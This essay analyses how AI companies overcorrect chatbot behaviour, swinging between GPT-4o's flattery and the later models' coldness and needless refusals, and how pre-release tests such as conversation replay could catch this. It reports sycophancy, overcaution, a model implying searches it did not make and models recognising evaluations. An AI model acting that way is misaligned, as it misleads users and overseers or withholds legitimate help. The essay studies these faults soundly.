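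Suppose a rival with a million weekly users has a fault a hundred times as common. If they used it and posted about it as often as ChatGPT's users do, its users would see 1,000 grotesque answers a week and post ten screenshots. Someone who counted screenshots would think ChatGPT was nine times worse, even though the rival's answers were a hundred times as likely to be grotesque.

The screenshots would also be a poor guide to whether a repair had worked. If OpenAI removed 90% of the fault, nine new screenshots would still appear each week, enough to persuade many people that nothing had changed. But 9,000 bad answers a week is still a lot if they tell people to stop taking epilepsy medication.

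People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this habit can spread a belief through a society. After a striking event, people who know little about a risk adopt the apparent beliefs of others, and some go along to avoid disapproval. The more often people repeat the belief, the more plausible it seems. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and they call people who try to start one by drawing attention to particular cases "availability entrepreneurs".

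Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but reported that the levels were not threatening. The press kept publishing frightening stories, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised a campaign that reached national television. Officials agreed to relocate more than 900 families, and in 1980 Congress approved $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein judged in 1999 that nobody had proved the contamination ever posed a significant risk.

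During the scare, the local health department gave residents reassuring test results without explaining them, and the numbers "had no meaning" to them. Bing's good user ratings in February 2023 were not reassuring either, because they did not show how often the chatbot told users it loved them.

The ridicule of GPT‑4o in April 2025 had some features of a cascade. People who had seen a few flattering answers baited ChatGPT for more, and each new screenshot made the fault easier to call to mind. One X user called GPT‑4o "the most misaligned model released to date by anyone", in a post that Engadget reproduced. The criticism was exaggerated in places, but the flattery was real. Anyone could check for it by asking ChatGPT about a terrible idea, and OpenAI soon admitted the fault.

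Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that a cascade can do good by forcing attention to a problem that people have noticed but not dealt with. This happened with GPT‑4o, when OpenAI did not act on its testers' doubts until the public ridiculed the model.

The scandal over Gemini's pictures lasted longer, and the order on "woke AI" opened with similar examples seventeen months later. An old case can therefore still shape the rules for every company's models, even if the original product has improved.

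Political scientists study the same problem in governments. Maor and Tosun's *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response* describes a theory that policy swings between underreaction and overreaction because institutions don't respond to information in proportion to its importance. OpenAI fit that pattern when it responded slowly to worrying private emails in March 2025 and very quickly to public ridicule in April.

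In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) explain that people may take excessive precautions when a frightening event comes easily to mind, and may fail to act when no such event does. Overconfidence can make the excessive precautions worse. In *Policy overreaction*, Maor (2012) bases his account of excessive or premature policies on the finding that many people trust their intuitions too much. An executive who has just read an appalling transcript may feel certain about what is wrong with the model, even if its engineers don't yet understand the fault.

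Fear can also spread between decision makers. *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction* (Hafsi and Baba, 2022) uses three countries' responses to Covid‑19 to describe a process in which negative emotions build up, fear spreads and leaders begin to imitate one another. There is little evidence of such imitation among AI companies. Character.AI and OpenAI both tightened their rules for teenagers in autumn 2025, but each was already facing its own lawsuits.

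*Incomplete assessments*, a study of the pandemic, also offers a test for whether a policy does too much or too little. It asks whether the policy's intensity, timing and scope are justified by the scale of the problem, the evidence and the wider consequences. The timing of Google's pause on pictures of people was defensible, but its scope was too wide. It is harder to say whether its intensity was justified, because Google never published how often the feature went wrong.

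### Accurate complaints that push in opposite directions

People sue over serious harm but hardly ever over a needless refusal. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, counts at least 13 suits against OpenAI after reports that linked long conversations with GPT‑4o to seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. The article stresses that the reports don't establish causation. Even if every allegation is true, the suits don't show how many people ChatGPT has wrongly refused to help.

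Extra caution can also harm people. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that nobody can be cautious about everything, because every precaution creates new hazards. People overlook those hazards when the original danger is much easier to picture. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot is much easier to picture than someone giving up on a question about a missed dose after the chatbot refuses twice to answer.

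User ratings push the other way, because many people reward agreement. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of reactions to OpenAI's explanation, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any training on thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Users may give a needless refusal a thumbs-down, but they are unlikely to report flattery they enjoy.

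An assistant can swing between being too agreeable and too cold, even if every complaint is accurate, when complaints about the two faults arrive through different channels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant starts one point too agreeable. People harmed by its agreeableness sue, and the company learns of the harm two quarters after it occurs. Customers complain when the assistant is too cold, and the company hears from them after one quarter. Each quarter, the company reverses the full amount of whatever fault it has just heard about.

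| Quarter | Behaviour (+ too agreeable, − too cold) | Complaints arriving | Change for next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | None | None |
| 2 | +1 | None | None |
| 3 | +1 | Lawsuits about quarter 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | Lawsuits about quarter 2 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | Lawsuits about quarter 3 | −1 |
| 6 | −2 | Customers, about quarter 5 | +1 |
| 7 | −1 | Customers, about quarter 6 | +2 |
| 8 | +1 | Customers, about quarter 7 | +1 |
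| 9 | +2 | None | None |

In quarter 4 the assistant behaves exactly as intended. But lawsuits about earlier quarters keep arriving, and the company makes the assistant colder twice more. Customers then complain about the coldness, and keep doing so after the company has begun to fix it. By quarter 9 the assistant is twice as agreeable as it was at the start. This happens without anyone lying or exaggerating, because the company treats complaints about old versions as if they described the current one.

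Smaller corrections would have helped. If the company had corrected only half of each reported fault, the assistant would have become 0.75 too cold and later at most about 0.19 too agreeable.

OpenAI went through a similar sequence in 2025. By the time the Raines sued over GPT‑4o in August, the company had already made GPT‑5 the default instead, having trained it to be less agreeable. OpenAI added more caution in October and was getting complaints about condescension by early 2026. But GPT‑5 had done badly on OpenAI's hardest tests for psychosis and mania, so the company was also responding to a fault in its current model.

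The example also simplifies by putting agreeableness and coldness at opposite ends of one scale. A company can receive complaints from both sides at once if its model is too soothing for most people and still too agreeable for a few.

One-sided complaints can also influence what a company measures. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models followed safety instructions in 99% of simulated long conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for earlier ones. This is an important improvement in the fault that led to the lawsuits, but OpenAI has disclosed much less about false alarms.

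### Other explanations for the swings

Delay, salience and one-sided complaints explain OpenAI's changes between April 2025 and March 2026 fairly well, because the company repeatedly responded to whichever fault had most recently attracted attention. Other explanations fit some cases better.

Training may be too crude to change one trait without disturbing others. Llama 2's needless refusals, for example, came from its safety training and not from a reaction to any scandal. Crude training also contributed to GPT‑4o's flattery, if OpenAI is right that several changes were beneficial alone but harmful together. However, GPT‑4 was almost as safe as Llama 2 with far fewer needless refusals, so better training was possible. Crude training also doesn't explain why a company later decides to push in the opposite direction.

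Some overcorrections are deliberate. Maor (2019) argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* that politicians sometimes overreact on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters, and that this can be effective. He adds that leaders who first do too little in order to avoid blame may later do too much intentionally. Microsoft's turn limit fits this account well, because the company first suggested only a minor change and then imposed a limit that it knew would interrupt ordinary conversations. Microsoft doesn't answer to voters, but it was trying to win people over to a new product.

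Other deliberate changes are experiments. OpenAI says it is always trying new reward signals and that each has its quirks. By the time it withdrew the flattering update to GPT‑4o in April 2025, it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. A company that experiments this often will sometimes make a model worse without trying to correct anything. This explanation fits the April update better than overcorrection does, since OpenAI was not trying to make a cold model warmer. In its first account of the episode, copied in its developer forum, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an established part of teaching its models, so the experiment may have mainly given users' reactions more weight.

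The behaviour a company wants can also change while the model stays the same. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Warmth that seems harmless when a model helps with homework is riskier when people confide in it. In October OpenAI revised its Model Spec to discourage emotional reliance, which made some of GPT‑4o's most popular habits look like faults. In the equation, x would jump because its zero point, the behaviour the company wants, had moved.

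This helps explain why OpenAI retired GPT‑4o in February 2026 despite a louder protest than the one that had saved it in August. OpenAI's stated reasons, low usage and a warmer replacement, were also good ones. But changing standards can't explain everything about GPT‑4o, because its tendency to endorse delusions did rise during 2024.

Competition best explains the timing of GPT‑5.2, which OpenAI launched soon after Altman declared a code red over Google's new model. OpenAI did not choose the date because of complaints about ChatGPT's behaviour. But competition doesn't explain the model's condescending tone, which more likely came from the autumn's safety training.

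Competition may matter most through its effect on the other channels. In his "Code Orange" message of October 2025, Nick Turley reportedly treated the safer ChatGPT's poor reception as a competitive problem. A company with no serious rival could have waited to see whether users got used to the new tone, but OpenAI had reason to respond quickly and strongly to any complaint that might drive customers away.

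## Whether evaluation before release can damp the swings

A company that finds a fault before release can fix it without waiting for screenshots or a lawsuit, and so avoid much of the delay that makes corrections overshoot. This requires tests that detect the fault and show how common it is. The tests also have to measure the opposite fault, because otherwise the company can't tell a repair from an overcorrection.

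Suppose a company wants its assistant to respond better to people in distress. It tests two possible updates on 1,000 conversations with people in distress and 1,000 with people who are fine (the numbers are invented).

| Version | Dangerous answers to people in distress | Needless lectures to people who are fine |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 100 | 20 |
| Update A | 20 | 300 |
| Update B | 40 | 30 |

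If the company ran only the first test, it would release A. With both results, it would probably choose B, which prevents most of the dangerous answers and lectures only slightly more than the current model.

The choice also depends on how many people are in each group. If one conversation in a thousand involves someone in distress, a million conversations include 1,000 that do and 999,000 that don't. Across that million, A would prevent 20 more dangerous answers than B but add about 270,000 lectures. Someone who thinks those 20 answers could lead to deaths might still prefer A. The tests can't determine which is better, but they show the company the tradeoff.

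OpenAI used to publish scores for how often its models avoided unsafe answers and how often they complied with harmless requests. These scores appeared in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-4.5 system card* reports both, and its harmless requests include XSTest's question about killing a Python process. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* also includes harmless requests that mention something dangerous, such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish.

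For GPT‑5, OpenAI scored its tests of disallowed content only on whether answers were unsafe. It had also begun training models to give as much help as its safety rules allow, instead of either complying or refusing. That may explain the change, since counting refusals is less informative when many answers are partly helpful. But a partly helpful answer can still be needlessly cautious, as GPT‑5.2's reply about archery was.

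### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

After withdrawing the flattering GPT‑4o update, OpenAI promised on 2 May 2025 to treat faults in a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. This applied even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a fault was a tester's impression. The company was also adding tests for sycophancy to its review.

OpenAI soon had a test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how models scored when given a fixed set of messages that could draw a flattering answer, with lower scores being better. GPT‑4o scored 0.145, GPT‑5's everyday model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. The everyday model's score was 64% lower than GPT‑4o's, and early A/B tests of those two models with real users gave similar results. Sycophancy was 69% less common with the GPT‑5 model among free users and 75% less common among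 paying users.

That agreement is encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT‑5. If the grader missed a subtle kind of flattery, the training would not have discouraged it and a test with the same grader would not have found it. *GPT-5s are alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term, but argues that targeting one behaviour won't work in the long term.

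OpenAI's sycophancy results also included no score for coldness. Users called GPT‑5 cold as soon as it came out, and OpenAI made it warmer less than two weeks later. A company with a working test for flattery can therefore still overcorrect. OpenAI might have caught the problem before release by testing for coldness, especially if some of the raters had never been attached to GPT‑4o. Their reactions would have helped separate dislike of GPT‑5 from grief over the old model.

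The release of GPT-5.1 Instant in November was a harder case for the promise to block launches. By then OpenAI had added tests of emotional reliance and mental health to its regular safety review. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version of GPT-5 released on 3 October, both in offline tests and in a preliminary A/B test. OpenAI launched it anyway and said it was investigating.

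The decision was defensible, because the difference in the A/B test could easily have been due to chance and GPT‑5.1 Instant still did better than the August version of GPT‑5. But OpenAI had promised to act on imperfect evidence, and it had a warning from two kinds of test. Under that promise, managers could evidently still decide that a warning was too weak to act on.

GPT‑5.2 Instant, which users soon found condescending, came out a month after GPT‑5.1 Instant. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that failures on the mental health test fell from 11.7% to 0.5% between the two models, while failures on the emotional reliance test rose from 5.5% to 6.2%.

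The mental health result looks excellent, but the test could not have revealed the condescension. In every situation OpenAI included, the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and an answer passes if it contains nothing the company disallows. Telling someone to take a breath is allowed, and the test includes no calm users who would find it insulting. GPT‑5.2 Instant may have resembled update A in the example, but OpenAI published no figure for the second column.

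The card has no section on sycophancy or over-refusal either, though OpenAI may have run tests that it did not publish. OpenAI did report that GPT‑5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text, and it added safeguards to limit the effect. The same model could therefore be too permissive on one subject and too cautious on another, and an average refusal rate would not reveal either fault.

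OpenAI's other promises from May 2025 have a mixed record.

- The company planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some updates before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. They may use the model quite differently from someone who talks to ChatGPT about their marriage.
- It promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions, which outsiders can't easily check. When OpenAI replaced GPT‑5.2 Instant, it credited users' feedback with the improvements in tone.
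- It promised better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, and in 2026 it published a set of 596 conversations for this purpose, though the overall pass rate can hide a swing.
- It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its GPT‑5.3 Instant announcement, for example, it warned that answers in Japanese and Korean could sound stilted.

### Replaying real conversations

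OpenAI has since developed a method that comes closer to measuring how a model will behave after launch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and removed identifying information. They then cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply.

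GPT‑5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment and encouraging harmful dependence. The share of bad replies served as a forecast, which the researchers checked after the launch by grading real replies in the same way. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT‑5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

Replay was most accurate on large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and tests built from difficult prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

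For GPT‑5.4, however, replay did about as well overall as assuming that nothing had changed since GPT‑5.2. It gave the better forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is useful for catching overcorrections, because the ones users notice are usually large changes.

In one of its failures, replay predicted that GPT‑5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, slightly below GPT‑5.2's actual rate of 12.6. GPT‑5.4's actual rate was 32.1. If OpenAI had relied on the forecast, it would have expected a small improvement in a fault that became two and a half times as common. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real ChatGPT, and they think engineers can reduce those differences.

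The researchers also tested whether replay could find a fault that nobody had anticipated. GPT‑5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A later automated search through replayed answers found this habit, so the method would have caught it before launch. However, the test covered one fairly common behaviour, which OpenAI already knew about when the search was run.

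Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT‑5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its answers for replayed conversations were much closer to those for real ones. In some traditional alignment tests, GPT‑5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in more than a quarter of cases, though a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently.

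So far, OpenAI has applied the method mainly to faults other than those in this history. The study covers only the Thinking models, while the complaints about preachiness concerned GPT‑5.2 Instant. None of the 20 categories covers needless refusals, condescension or everyday flattery. Adding them would require new grader instructions, which would be hard to write well, but the rest of the method could stay the same. Because most people in a random sample are not in crisis, replay could show how often a model treats someone as fragile when they are fine.

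OpenAI used replay before it released GPT‑5.5 in April 2026. It estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates could be significantly biased.

A replayed conversation stops after one new reply, so it can't show how a user would react. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also tested GPT‑5.5 with simulated users that respond to the model over a long conversation. Such tests could reveal whether a model becomes more agreeable as a user keeps pressing it.

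Simulated users may not talk like real ones, though. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service assistants, the customer used 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. The simulation ranked the best and worst of four versions of one assistant correctly but reversed the middle two. A company could use such a test to reject a bad version, but should be cautious about using it to make small adjustments to tone.

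### How Anthropic tested Claude's personal advice

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic looked for flattery in users' conversations with Claude. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier then selected about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Anthropic sorted these into nine subjects.

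A second classifier checked for sycophancy, such as Claude agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. It flagged 9% of conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall figure alone would have greatly understated the problem for people asking about their partners.

Anthropic decided to work on relationships first because people ask about them so often. Relationships accounted for 12% of the conversations in the study, or about 4,500. A quarter of those, about 1,100, were sycophantic, making up roughly a third of all the sycophantic conversations.

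Anthropic then looked for a cause. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in conversations about other subjects. Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when people pushed back, twice as often as when they did not.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations in which someone criticises Claude's first assessment or gives a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two answers to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The constitution also includes honesty and respect for people's autonomy, so the training did not simply reward disagreement.

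To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them. The new models treated the earlier flattery as their own, which made it harder to stop. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic cautions that much else had changed between the models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

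Like the test made of requests that Claude 2.1 had refused, this one is biased in favour of newer models. It also doesn't measure the opposite fault. A two-sided version would include cases where Claude should hold its position when a user pushes back and cases where it should admit that the user is right, so that a model couldn't score well by always standing firm.

In one of Anthropic's examples, someone wanted Claude to praise their writing and then estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Claude Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information. Declining was sensible, since nobody can judge intelligence from a writing sample. But a model that refused to say whether the writing was any good would score just as well on a test that counted only flattery.

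### What the tests still miss

Most tests look for a fault that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI added its sycophancy test after the flattering update and its tests for emotional reliance after a summer of disturbing reports. An automated search through replayed answers can find some new faults, but only if it classifies them as faults. A reviewer in December 2025, for example, might have thought GPT‑5.2's advice to take a breath was kind.

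Tone is hard to score for a similar reason. Even clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether ChatGPT's answers to people in distress were acceptable, and ordinary users differ more widely in what they want. Asking users for a thumbs-up would bring back the bias towards flattery. It might work better to ask them something more specific, such as whether the assistant wrongly assumed something about their feelings.

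Some harms also take longer to develop than a test lasts. In an A/B test of a few days, people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot may look like satisfied customers. A company could keep a small group on the old version for several months and compare how they and users of the new version are doing. But if the new version seems likely to harm people, continuing the experiment to measure the harm would be hard to justify.

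Finally, managers can overrule a warning, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. More tests don't remove that problem, because out of twenty scores, some will usually get worse. A company that decides beforehand how large a decline would stop the launch has less room to explain one away afterwards.

### Other ways to reduce the swings

A slower rollout would limit the damage from faults that tests miss. OpenAI released the flattering GPT‑4o update to everyone in two days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If it had started with 1% of them, about five million people would have had the new version. That would probably have been enough to produce the same ridicule while everyone else still had the old one.

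A larger first stage also helps with rare faults. OpenAI explained that its A/B results for GPT‑5.1 were uncertain because the tests were fairly small and bad answers were so rare. A standard formula gives the number of replies, n, that a company needs to grade from each version:

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates of the fault. The factor of 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If the old rate is 12.6 per 100,000, as it was for emotional reliance with GPT‑5.2 Thinking, detecting a 50% increase would take about 620,000 replies from each version. Grading that many replies is a lot of work, but five million users would produce enough of them within days.

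A slow rollout helps only if the company checks for the right things. The A/B test of OpenAI's flattering update was in effect the first stage of a rollout, and the company went ahead because users in the test liked the update.

Smaller changes are less likely to overshoot, and they make it easier to see which one caused a problem, but they also let a dangerous fault last longer. Gradual correction therefore suits faults of tone much better than faults that can kill someone, such as encouraging suicide.

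Letting users set the tone reduces the need for a single compromise. OpenAI promised a choice of personalities after the April update and has offered one since GPT‑5. But most of the default's effects remain for people who never open the settings. Someone losing touch with reality may also choose the warmest setting, so the company still has to make sure no setting encourages delusions.

A published specification lets users and the company judge an assistant against the same fixed standard. Without one, a user may report bluntness as a fault when the company intended it. The Model Spec did not prevent the flattery of April 2025, but it made it hard for OpenAI to claim that the behaviour was intended. It would be more useful if each rule came with tests for both too much and too little of the behaviour it covers.

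Outside evaluators could check what a company reports about itself. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked which tests OpenAI had used for the April update, what score would have stopped the launch, and who approved it. An outsider who knows the score but not the threshold can't tell whether the company ignored a warning.

Williams and colleagues offer one way to make such checks easier. They fixed their predictions for GPT‑5.4 before looking at the real results, though after the model was released. If a company published its forecasts before each launch, outsiders could later see how accurate they were and whether the company had released a model it expected to be worse.

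Evaluators without access to private conversations can do some of this work. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is too low to justify approving a launch, but it could help an independent group decide where to look more closely. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, before many people began confiding in chatbots as they do now.

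### Complaints that testing can't prevent

Even very good tests would leave some rare faults for the public to find. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear when a company replays a million. The chance is about 10%. But with nine billion conversations a week, as in the earlier example of ChatGPT's size, the failure would happen about 900 times a week. Journalists would still have shocking transcripts to publish, and the company would have to decide how strongly to respond. With good measurements, it could at least tell whether a shocking answer was one of 900 that week or one of nine million.

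Testing also does little for people who object to losing a particular model. Even if OpenAI had shown that GPT‑5 was better than GPT‑4o on every measure, someone who missed Rui would still have wanted him back.

Nor can a test settle a political dispute, such as the one over Grok, in which people disagree about how the assistant should answer.

Lawsuits will continue for some time because they concern conversations that have already happened. Better testing should reduce the harm that leads to new lawsuits, though the risk that a bad test result will become evidence in court may tempt managers to test less.
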